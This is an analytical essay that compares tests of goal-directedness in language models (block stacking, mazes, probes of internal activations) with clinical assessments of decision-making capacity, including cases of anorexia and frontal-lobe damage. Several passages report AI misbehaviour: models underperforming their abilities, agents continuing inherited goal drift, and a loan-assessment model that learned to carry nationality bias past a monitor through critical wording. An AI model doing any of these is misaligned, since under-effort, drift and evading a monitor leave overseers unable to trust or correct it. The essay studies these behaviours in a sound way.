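"Actual" is what the model achieved, "random" is what it would achieve by choosing actions at random, and "achievable" is the best an agent with the model's measured abilities could do.

In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. The model builds a 17 cm tower, but given its skill at measuring blocks, it could have reached 18 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67, so it achieved two thirds of the improvement over random choice that its abilities allowed. The formula doesn't include the 19 cm that a perfect builder might have reached, so a clumsy model that does its best still scores 1. Random behaviour scores 0, anything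 worse scores below 0, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

The blocks exist only as text. The model types a command, such as measuring block a or stacking it on block b, and a program returns the result. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. Averaging readings reduces the typical error, for example from 0.9 cm with one reading of a 9 cm block to 0.45 cm with four and 0.3 cm with nine. According to the instructions, readings are noisy, repeating them helps, and the model may take any number of them.

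Everitt and colleagues set four tasks and tested the abilities behind them separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Starting from known heights, split all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing possible splits, evaluating them, choosing the best |
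| Plan and execute | Find the best split and also build it | Listing, evaluating, choosing, building |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, find the best split and build it | Estimating, listing, evaluating, choosing, building |

On the plan-and-execute task, the program replaces the model's action with a random one 20% of the time, and 20% of the time it adds a distracting passage from Wikipedia to its own reply. The puzzles are small, with only 3 ways to split three blocks into two towers, 7 ways for four blocks and 15 for five. In one run with blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm, Gemini 2.0 Flash listed every split and correctly left the tallest block on its own.

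Nobody can observe the achievable result directly, so the researchers simulate it. For information gathering, they ask the model in a separate test to estimate the height of one block, repeat this many times, and record its errors. The simulation then takes the blocks from a real run, adds one of the recorded errors to each true height, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and records that tower's true height. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the achievable result. Simulating the other tasks takes more steps. For cognitive effort, the simulation draws the number of splits the model managed to list, generates that many at random, adds the model's typical errors in evaluating them, and picks the apparent winner. It then moves as many blocks to the wrong tower as the model's record in choosing would predict.

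### How eight models scored

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and ability test, using three, four and five blocks. They excluded very long runs, usually those over about 100 steps, and dropped models from tasks the models failed to understand. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them.

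Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They apparently fell short on the two tasks that involve measuring, but the gap was small enough that it could be noise. *GDM paper*, a forum commentary on the experiment, puts both models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and calls the test mostly saturated, meaning that it has little room left to show improvement. Everitt and colleagues stress the shortfall in the same data. Both descriptions are fair, but saturation is the bigger problem for testing later models.

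The scale also covers a short physical distance. Over many sets of blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm. A perfect builder would average 16.25 cm with three blocks and 17.5 cm with five, so the range from 0 to 1 covers at most 1.25 or 2.5 cm. Losing 3 mm lowers the score by about a quarter of a point with three blocks and an eighth with five.

A model can score high on goal-directedness without getting a good result. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others in the larger task, which lowered their scores.

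When models fell short, they had often measured too little. In one transcript of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks only once. It wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements of each, added "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a suboptimal arrangement. At least three of its five readings were wrong, because they were above 10 cm and no block in the task was that tall.

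This looks very much like a person cutting corners, and the transcript shows that the model could state the right strategy. It is less clear why the model stopped. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models' stated intention to explore has little or no correlation with how much information their actions gain. The explanation there is that the models mean to explore but lack the competence to identify where the uncertainty is greatest. That seems less plausible for the blocks, where exploring only means repeating a command. Every model repeated the command significantly more often when its only task was to find a block's height than when measuring was the first step of a larger task.

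Taking fewer measurements isn't a fault in itself, because a model only has to know which two blocks are tallest to build the tallest tower. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two most promising of four blocks four times each and the others once, and built the best possible tower. The low number of measurements is evidence of a lack of goal-directedness only because most models also failed to arrange the blocks optimally.

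A long conversation might also make a model worse at everything. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash a partial exception, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and two further measures gave similar orders. The first was whether a model rebuilds a tower of blocks after it collapses, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. The second was how many readings a model takes when its only task is to find the height of one block, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash did not fit. Everitt and colleagues take this as partial support for the view that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. The support is modest because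 the experiments covered only eight models, all of them stacking blocks.

### Encouragement and discouragement

Everitt and colleagues also varied the wording of the instructions, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". On the information-gathering task, encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. They add that even the encouraged model performed far below its abilities, which is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect average score.

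Later experiments suggest that it is easier to reduce a model's effort than to increase it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short motivational messages before various tasks and gave them to five models, most no newer than those in the block experiment. Calling the task meaningless or futile reliably led to shorter and worse answers, and another language model rated the apparent effort as lower. Messages meant to motivate, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects on performance. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that neither tips nor threats meaningfully changed performance on difficult academic benchmarks.

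It isn't obvious that any of this concerns motivation. In their futility message, Nahum and colleagues tell the model that there is "no point in trying hard". A model that then tries less hard may be doing as it was told, in which case it is faithfully pursuing the goal it was given.

### What the score takes for granted

The method works only if models try harder on the short ability tests than on the full tasks. If a model makes equally little effort on both, the tests underestimate its ability. Suppose the model in the tower example had also been careless when estimating heights, so that the simulation put the achievable tower at 17 cm instead of 18 cm. Its score would rise from 0.67 to 1, although it built the same tower. Everitt and colleagues find it intuitive that short tasks require less goal-directedness, and they point out that performance dropped in the longer ones. That drop shows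 that the models held back more on the full tasks, but it doesn't rule out that they also held back on the short ones.

A model must also understand how the subtasks fit together, or the researchers will mistake poor planning for a lack of effort. Judging from the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach. But on every task except information gathering, the researchers had to nudge the models before they all reliably grasped that their first arrangement might not be the best.

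*GDM paper* notes another limit, which is that the method only works on tasks that divide cleanly into parts, so that the result for the whole can be calculated from results on the parts. Stacking blocks qualifies, but writing a report or negotiating a contract doesn't. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that a model's score on divisible tasks is some evidence of how it behaves on other tasks. Even a divisible task can miss a weakness, since several models got full marks for cognitive effort but lower marks on other tasks.

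Finally, as with MEG, a low score doesn't show that a model has no goals, because it may have goals other than the one it was assigned. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops after one reading could be serving those aims very well. Everitt and colleagues accept this because they want to know how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They note that people and animals also trade off an assigned task against saving energy.

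Newer models have replaced all eight, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models, so the individual scores are weak evidence about current systems. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides some evidence on newer models. In its experiments, AI agents trade stocks for a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise its profits. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift. Everitt and colleagues started every task afresh, so their score would not detect this weakness.

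### A maze and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in a form that lets researchers inspect its internal activity. The model receives a text map with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and gives one move at a time. A standard route-finding algorithm can compute the shortest path, so the researchers can classify every move as optimal or not. They generated 300 maps, from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15 and from empty rooms to narrow mazes, and ran the model ten times on each. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest maps and 78.7% on the largest. All its moves were optimal in empty rooms, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes.

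Arghal and colleagues then rotated the maps by 90 degrees, reflected them, exchanged rows and columns, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes alters the length of the best route, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's behaviour. They conclude that the model responds to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. The test seems too weak to support that conclusion, because a model with a habit of moving right would do better on some mirrored maps and worse on others. If the original maps favour no direction, these gains and losses cancel out, and the comparison would not detect the habit. Measuring how much the result changes on each map would be a stronger check.

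The experiments with keys are more revealing. In one set of maps, a locked door blocks the way and the model has to fetch a key to reach the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The success rate alone would not have shown this. In a third set of maps, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

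Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instructions don't fully suppress this association. The instructions themselves may also cause the behavior. They explain how keys and doors work, stress that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, and include an example map with both. A model that has just read this has some reason to fetch a key when it sees one. Repeating the experiment without the explanation would help distinguish the two possibilities.

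The 67.3% figure also needs a baseline. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same route on the matching maps without a key, and it may have preferred that side anyway. If it were otherwise indifferent between the routes, we would expect 50%, and chance would rarely produce a figure as high as 67.3% in about 100 runs. They also report that the model succeeded less often with the key present, 71.4% against 75.5%, but a difference of about four runs in a hundred could easily be luck.

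Arghal and colleagues deliberately let the model see the whole map. When they hid parts of it, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends, and so did the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking. The researchers couldn't tell whether this showed a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness, so they left that version out. Their results therefore don't cover gathering information, where the models in the block experiment most clearly fell short.

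### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to recover some fact from those numbers. If a probe can locate the goal on maps it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the goal's location, but the model may not use that information.

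Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to classify each square of the map as wall, open, goal or agent, using activations from just before the model starts to reason. It classified roughly 70% of squares correctly. A simpler, linear probe reached 39.1% on maps where the main probe reached 75.7%, so the model seems to store the layout in a nonlinear form. The main probe rarely misses the goal, but it also labels neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess at the goal's position is less than two steps off on average.

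Arghal and colleagues treat this decoded map as the model's belief about its surroundings. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. They infer that many failures come from a mistaken picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That inference is stronger than the results support. If the decoded map were what the model believed, it should predict the model's moves better than the real map does, but it predicted them slightly worse on maps of every size. Conversely, between 61% (on the largest maps) and 87% (on the smallest) of the moves that looked like mistakes on the decoded map were optimal on the real one. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so a somewhat inaccurate map will make many mistakes look optimal by chance.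 Arghal and colleagues get better predictions if they allow several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives every move more chances to count as correct.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. From activations before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. From activations after the reasoning, it predicted the next move more accurately (66.5%, up from 41.5%), but longer plans and the maze layout were harder to decode. The model's focus appears to narrow to the next move as it reasons.

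To test whether the activations cause the moves, the researchers replaced them with activations from a version of the map in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in all the layers at once. So a probe can read the goal's position from a single layer even though altering that layer alone doesn't change the model's move.

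In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found much stronger causal evidence in a different model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They gave it programming assignments with two to four listed steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Attention heads are the components through which a model draws on earlier text, and the researchers identified 122 whose output encodes the next step. A plain-English description generated from this output matched the next step about 90% of the time, even before the model had begun to write that step. When the researchers copied the output into an unfinished program in another language, the model carried out the same step there in up to 96% of cases. Another language model judged these matches and gave credit for partial ones.

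Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the assignment, compares it with the code written so far, and works out what remains, rather than forming a goal once and holding on to it. When they changed what 250 attention heads read in the assignment, the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time. The evidence that the heads also track progress is weaker. A similar intervention on that part of the mechanism worked about 57% of the time, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

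Whether this amounts to having a goal depends on the theory. Some theories treat an intention as a single state that an agent keeps active until the job is done, which the model lacks. On others, retrieving the goal whenever it is needed is enough, and people may do the same. A sceptic could add that the assignment lists every step, so the heads may encode only which instruction comes next. Sen Sharma and colleagues also note that models of this size don't reliably keep to a goal when they meet unexpected obstacles, and many people would regard such persistence as the clearest sign of having a goal.

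## Whether the two kinds of test measure the same thing

Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a system uses its abilities, whereas a doctor assessing capacity measures how well a patient can understand and weigh up a decision, so a subject can do well on either test and badly on the other. Everitt and colleagues deliberately take ability out of their score, so a weak model that uses all the ability it has gets the top score. A woman with severe dementia who tries as hard as she can will still fail the doctor's assessment, while a patient who grasps everything at once and chooses after half a minute's thought will pass.

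### Ability by ability

The table sets each of the four abilities beside the nearest thing that researchers check in an AI system.

| Ability | What the assessor looks for in a patient | Nearest counterpart in tests of AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | She can paraphrase the diagnosis, the treatment and its risks | The model can estimate a block's height; its decoded map of a maze is accurate |
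| Appreciation | She believes that the facts apply to her | The model has its own position on the map right |
| Reasoning | She compares options and their consequences, and her choice follows from her explanation | The model can list and evaluate the options; the system adapts when its actions have new consequences |
| Expressing a choice | She states a decision clearly | Any action |
| None of the four | | The system carries out the choice, with effort and persistence |

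The two kinds of test come closest to measuring the same thing when they test understanding. Everitt and colleagues check a model's estimates, and Arghal and colleagues decode where a model locates the goal, to find out whether the model has the facts right. A doctor asks a patient to paraphrase the diagnosis for the same reason.

Appreciation has a much weaker counterpart in the goal-directedness tests. A model that places itself on the wrong square is mistaken about its own situation, a little like the woman who can repeat that her feet are gangrenous but expects them to heal. But her mistake matters because of what she could lose. None of these tests establishes that anything is at stake for the model, and researchers can calculate a score without knowing whether anything is.

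Clinicians usually set a low bar for reasoning. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, notes that many philosophers would hardly recognise it as a reasoning requirement. The patient must be able to consider several possible outcomes and see, to some degree, what they imply for her own values. This requirement still concerns how she reaches her choice, whereas MEG scores only actions. A mouse that runs to the cheese by reflex gets the same MEG score as one that thinks first, provided they make the same moves. Kenton and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the agent must adapt when the experimenter changes the consequences, but a system could pass it by trial and error without comparing possible outcomes.

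The last row of the table shows the largest difference. Assessors in a capacity interview don't score a patient on whether she later takes the tablets she agreed to.

### A thermostat, a chess engine, a believer and a chatbot

A thermostat that always takes the best action for keeping a room at the set temperature gets the maximum MEG score for a choice between on and off, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per decision. A chess engine that always plays the single best move for winning scores higher because it has more options. It gets ln 30, or 3.4 nats, in a position with 30 legal moves, and 136 nats over 40 such positions. Both would fail a capacity assessment at the first question because neither can put anything into its own words.

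Letting the engine explain in words why one move is better than another would not help much. A generous examiner might accept the explanation as reasoning about chess, but the engine could not relate the game to anything else that matters to it, for instance by deciding that it would be kinder to let a child win.

A patient who refuses a blood transfusion because her religion forbids it is a harder case for the goal-directedness tests. Suppose she has a 90% chance of surviving with the transfusion and a 20% chance without it. She understands this, believes it, and explains that she would rather risk death than break with her faith. On the usual view, she has capacity. Under a principle that Hawkins calls value neutrality, assessors may not find a patient incapable simply because of what she wants or chooses, however unusual it is.

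Her score for goal-directedness depends on which goal she is scored against. A random choice gives her a 55% chance of survival, the best choice gives her 90%, and her own choice gives her 20%. If the tester supplies survival as the goal, she scores (20 − 55) / (90 − 55) = −1 on Everitt and colleagues' formula. If the goal is obedience to her faith, she scores 1. MEG can't be used to tell which goal is hers, because avoiding an outcome scores as high as achieving it. Her refusal scores 0.69 nats either way, and it is as consistent with a wish to die as with devotion. A doctor can ask her which it is. A researcher who could only watch might adapt a method from Kenton and colleagues and offer her an operation that needs no transfusion. If she accepts, she was probably not trying to die.

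A test in which the tester supplies the goal has the same form as the outcome test that English law rejected. Developers still have good reason to test whether a model pursues a goal they give it, since they need to know whether their product works. But a low score on an assigned goal is poor evidence that a system lacks agency, just as refusing a transfusion is poor evidence that a patient lacks capacity.

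A chatbot that answered every MacCAT-T question correctly about an invented patient would score 20 out of 20, but the score would mean little because the decision is not the chatbot's own. To earn the appreciation points, the chatbot would have to pretend that it had the patient's disorder. If the proposed treatment were a foot amputation and the chatbot truthfully answered that it had no foot, it would lose those points.

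Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe this problem in general terms in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Language models readily play roles, so when a prompt leads a model to contradict something it stated elsewhere, it can be unclear whether the model is stating a falsehood or the prompt has changed what it believes. Smith and colleagues think attributing beliefs and goals to current models is difficult at best, and that at worst the evidence may not determine an answer.

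It would be fairer to interview the system about a decision that does affect it, such as whether its developers may retrain it. A good answer might then show appreciation, but it might also be a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, conditioning is the more likely explanation. An examiner could similarly change the facts of the decision and check whether the system's answers change where they should. Doctors seldom need to do this, because a patient who has just explained an unfamiliar diagnosis in her own words has probably understood it.

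### Levels of agency and the capacity to consent

Philosophers who ask whether AI systems could have morally important interests distinguish three levels of agency. An intentional agent uses beliefs, desires and intentions to set and pursue goals. A reflective agent can also consider its own beliefs and desires and endorse or reject them. A rational agent can, in addition, assess whether those beliefs and desires are justified and adopt principles as rules of conduct. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this requires consciousness.

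The goal-directedness tests can detect intentional agency at most. A high score shows only that attributing a goal to the system helps to predict its behaviour, and concluding that the system therefore has beliefs and desires requires a view like Dennett's. Doctors assume that a patient has intentional agency and look for a little rational agency, since she must be able to give reasons. Reflective agency plays almost no part in either kind of test, and nobody asks Appelbaum's patient, for example, whether she approves on reflection of her wish to die with her body intact.

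Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, proposes an assessment that combines both kinds of ability. The aim is to protect AI systems that may or may not be conscious during experiments that might harm them. An ethics committee first looks for behaviour that suggests inner experience, such as signs of distress that nobody trained the system to show. If there is any, the committee rates the system out of 5 on five capacities:

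- Agency is acting on one's own initiative. The signs of it include keeping to a goal across different interactions and resisting control.
- Capability is how much the system can affect its surroundings, from producing text to modifying itself.
- Knowledge includes applying information about an experiment to one's own welfare, so it covers some of what doctors call appreciation.
- Ethics is moral reasoning in situations that no rule anticipated.
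- Reasoning is foreseeing consequences, including consequences for oneself.

The committee then sets a level of autonomy and a level of protection, and normally one falls as the other rises. In Wolfson's main example, an AI system scores 4 for knowledge and 4 for reasoning but only 2 for agency, so it gets an autonomy level of 2 and a protection level of 4. It may express preferences about the research, but it cannot give fully informed consent and needs an advocate. A system can therefore give good answers and still not qualify to give full consent. Wolfson's reason is that a "no" may be only programmed output. A thermostat in a warm room leaves the heating off and a safety filter blocks harmful requests, but neither declines anything for its own sake.

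The agency score does not do this very well. Wolfson gives a self-driving car the same agency score, 2, as the system that gets an advocate. The car gets only the protection due to equipment, and only the signs of distress separate the two. A day-old baby has agency in Wolfson's sense because it moves by itself, yet nobody would accept its consent. Wolfson really wants evidence of goals that "originate internally rather than being imposed entirely from outside". Psychiatrists and philosophers have argued for two decades about whether to require something similar of patients, largely because of anorexia.

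### Anorexia and values of one's own

The argument began with a small study by Jacinta Tan and colleagues. *But I Don't Feel It* recounts that their clinical experience had made them suspect the MacCAT-T might not work for people with anorexia, so they added long interviews to it. They spoke to ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. According to Hawkins, all ten patients counted as competent on the MacCAT-T, although two clearly lacked appreciation. The rest seemed to know that they were ill but were unwilling to gain weight.

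*Appreciating Anorexia* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 2006) summarises the interviews, in which some patients knew they might die and said they would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting. The MacCAT-T had not revealed this. Tan and colleagues concluded that anorexia may compromise competence by changing what a person values, even when she understands and reasons normally.

Ten patients are too few to show how common this is. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a larger study, in which Elzakkers and colleagues assessed 70 women who had been ill for more than eight years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full mental capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. On the MacCAT-T, the numbers were 43 and 25. So the MacCAT-T detects impairment in many people with anorexia. But the similar totals do little to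 show that it catches everyone who is impaired, because clinicians trained to look for the same four abilities could overlook the same patients.

Hawkins illustrates the problem with the case of Terence, a young man based loosely on Tan's patients. He has had anorexia for two years and is dangerously thin. He knows that he is ill and may die, and says he would rather die than put on weight. Doctors find that he has capacity and respect his refusal, and some weeks later he dies of complications from starvation. His choice follows from his values, which the doctors may not question under value neutrality, but Hawkins thinks Terence lacked capacity.

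Tan and colleagues would allow assessors to discount "pathological values", meaning values that derive from the disorder. Charland (2007), in *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, agrees that some such notion is needed. Others try to manage with the existing criteria. Hawkins cites Grisso and Appelbaum, who appeal to appreciation, as an example. Many patients with anorexia deny that they are in danger, and an assessor can find them incapable on that basis, but Terence does not deny the danger.

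*Evaluating Medico-Legal Decisional Competency Criteria* argues against requiring authentic values, meaning values that are the patient's own. A legal criterion for competence determines whose decisions the state may override, so Whiting would judge it like any other law, by whether it is effective, proportionate and necessary. Clinicians would struggle to define and measure a person's enduring values. Many ordinary people also act against their deeper values, and a free society normally lets them. For example, the state rarely stops people from gambling heavily, even those who wish they didn't. Whiting also quotes an English judge who declined to add a wider test in a case about contraception because it would "set the bar too high".

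Whiting's argument that there is little need to widen the criteria for patients like Terence is less convincing. Whiting's reason is that many countries have separate mental health laws under which doctors can treat a patient who is dangerous to herself, whether or not she has capacity. But this keeps diagnosis and risk out of the functional test only by deciding the hard cases under a law based on them. Whiting acknowledges the complaint that such laws discriminate more than capacity law does.

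Some patients and observers think that assessors already infer incapacity from the diagnosis. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* cites critics who say capacity assessments are circular because they presume incapacity from the anorexia itself. An observer quoted in Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) thought the psychiatrists at an English court hearing had difficulty showing why the patient, Pam, lacked capacity, while Pam argued her case eloquently. The observer wondered whether a court could ever find a patient with anorexia capable of making decisions about treatment.

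Hawkins proposes a test that could find Terence incapable without asking where his values came from. A patient with all four abilities would still lack capacity if there was good evidence that they were making a serious mistake about their own interests, and if they had a condition known to make such mistakes more likely than usual. Assessors would judge the patient's interests by their likely happiness, their suffering, and their chance to pursue what matters to them. Several trained assessors would have to agree on the mistake; otherwise the patient's choice would stand. Terence would probably count as incapable, because he still has a good chance of recovery and of many years that he himself would value. Someone who has been ill for decades and has little prospect of recovery might count as capable of making the same refusal.

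This seems better than judging values by their origin, but it brings back part of the outcome test, because assessors have to decide that a choice is bad for the patient. The second condition limits which patients they may judge this way, but it doesn't make the judgement easier. *The ability to value* starts instead from the conflict that many patients report between wanting to be thin and not wanting to die. An assessor could examine how a patient deals with that conflict without deciding which value is correct.

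### Goals instilled by training

A requirement that goals be one's own would be harder for an AI system to meet than for a patient, because developers choose what to reward and do so for their own purposes. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the training process is an agent and the finished policy generally isn't, which lends some support to the idea that the goals belong to whoever set up the training. Developers could also train a system to accept any treatment and to explain calmly and coherently why it does. An assessor who observed value neutrality would have to accept that explanation, even though most people would say a person made to respond this way had been brainwashed.

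But people don't choose the sources of their values either. The woman who refuses a transfusion may have learned her faith from her parents before she was old enough to question it, and her doctors respect her refusal anyway. If an outside origin disqualified a value, nobody would have capacity. Anorexia also differs from training because it changes the values of a person who already had some, and her family may remember what she used to care about. A model has no values before training, so training displaces nothing, and the trained goals are the only ones that could be the model's own.

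That last argument is strongest for the first round of training. Developers generally train a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to behave in particular ways, and may later change it again. If the goals differ between versions, it is hard to say which are authentic. Asking whether the system endorses its goals on reflection does not solve the problem, because training can instil the endorsement along with the goal.

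A more workable test would ignore where a goal came from and check whether the system pursues it in varied situations, reconciles it with its other aims, and revises it when given a good reason. Many adults would do unevenly on such a test, which is a strong reason not to impose it on patients but a weaker reason not to use it on AI systems. Whiting's worry about proportionality concerns people who would lose authority over their own lives, and AI systems have no such authority to lose. Whiting's worry about measurement applies fully to AI systems, and is probably more serious for a system with no family or earlier life for the assessor to ask about.

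### Patients who interview well and cannot manage

Some patients with anorexia also find that they cannot act on the choices they make, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*. Damage to the frontal lobes of the brain can have this effect on much of daily life. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes an accountant, known as EVR, who lost parts of both frontal lobes in an operation. His IQ remained above 130, and he scored highly on tests of executive function, the skills used in planning and controlling what one does. But he could no longer do his job properly, and even fairly simple tasks took him hours.

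A patient can describe a sensible way of doing something and then fail to do it, despite understanding the instructions and being physically able to follow them. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox. One explanation is that a test in an office comes with clear rules and a definite task, whereas people have to organise most of daily life for themselves. *Autonomies in Interaction* calls the ability to make a decision decisional autonomy and the ability to carry it out executive autonomy. The MacCAT-T covers only the first.

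Assessors who rely on conversation can make fatal mistakes. In an article for The Conversation, the neuropsychologists George and Gilbert describe a woman who persuaded a series of professionals that she could live alone safely after a brain injury. But she could not make herself meals or remember to take the medication that kept her alive, and she died at home soon afterwards. George and Gilbert point out that a short interview provides the structure such patients need, so they sound competent while it lasts. An ordinary task such as shopping can reveal the problem. Psychiatrists interviewed for a study cited in *Shades of grey* have noticed the same thing in patients with alcohol-related brain damage, whose good verbal skills can hide serious impairment.

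The Mental Capacity Act does not mention executive functioning, but English judges have taken it into account. Community Care Inform's *The frontal lobe paradox, executive dysfunction and the Mental Capacity Act*, a guide for social workers, places executive dysfunction mainly under the ability to "use or weigh" information, but says it can affect understanding too. Assessors should look beyond fluent answers. They may need to watch the person making real decisions and gather evidence from family, friends and other professionals. One assessment may not be enough, because the assessor may have to show that the person repeatedly couldn't bring the relevant information to mind when it mattered. Neuropsychologists at the British Psychological Society want every capacity assessment to include evidence about how the person copes with important everyday tasks. Elkana (2024), in *Navigating the “frontal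 lobe paradox”*, similarly proposes adding real-life tasks to neuropsychological testing.

Assessors are sensible to ask for evidence of repeated inability, because healthy people also fail to do what they say they will. A smoker may sincerely resolve to quit on Monday and buy cigarettes on Tuesday. If one such lapse were enough for a finding of incapacity, assessors would have to find most adults incapable of everyday decisions, such as what to eat.

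There is little research behind the paradox. Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results and found only 28 relevant documents. Six of the seven case studies were from before 2000, and many of the later articles were opinion pieces that relied on those old cases or on each other. Newstead and colleagues do not dispute that standard tests miss some of the effects of frontal damage, but they warn against changing law and policy on such limited evidence. The cases show that good answers and poor conduct can occur in the same person, but they give little indication of how often this happens.

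### Models that state the right action and do something else

Language models have shown a similar gap between what they say and what they do. Gemini 1.5 Pro skipped the repeat measurements it had just recommended. In the 2026 biochemical experiments, models' stated intention to explore hardly predicted how much information their actions produced.

The block experiment also resembles the frontal cases in that the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one, much as an interviewer's questions keep a patient on track. An assessor who tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o only on building in isolation would have overestimated how well they build within a larger task.

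The causes may have nothing in common. EVR lost an ability he once had, whereas a language model could plausibly learn to give advice before it can reliably act on it, because it learns largely from text, which contains plenty of good advice and far fewer complete records of people following it. A model's actions in these experiments are also text, in the form of commands, so the gap is between two kinds of output. If a model stops early to serve some other aim from its training, it is more like the smoker than like EVR.

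A model's stated reasons can also differ from what causes its behaviour. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of it read the summary and made the decision. The researchers rewarded decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that explicitly mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. Smith and colleagues suspect that this was a reflex rather than a plan to conceal, though they think telling which it was would take further investigation.

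This model would do well on the MacCAT-T's last reasoning item, because the loan decisions did follow from the summaries. The problem was in how the model wrote the summaries. A researcher could discover it by submitting the same application under two nationalities and comparing the results, but not by reading one summary and one decision.

These experiments are far easier to run on a model than on a patient. A social worker may have to wait weeks to see whether someone repeatedly forgets her medication, while a researcher can give a model the same decision a hundred times in an afternoon, asking what it would do in half the runs and letting it act in the rest. Doctors can usually skip this comparison because most people who explain a decision well can also act on it, though patients like EVR are exceptions. Researchers would have to show that the same is true of a language model before relying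 on an interview with it.

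## How far assessors agree

A finding of incapacity takes away a patient's right to decide, so it shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different assessors agree about the same subject. Researchers have measured it for capacity assessments since the 1990s, and their results range from nearly perfect agreement to little better than chance. Much of the difference comes from what they asked the assessors to judge.

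### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two doctors assess the same 100 patients and reach these verdicts:

| | Doctor B: capable | Doctor B: incapable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor A: capable | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Doctor A: incapable | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 patients, which sounds respectable. But A finds 75% of patients capable and B finds 70%, so they would often agree even if they handed out these verdicts at random. Chance would produce joint findings of capacity in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of cases and joint findings of incapacity in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, or 60% agreement in all. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the doctors achieve:

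kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

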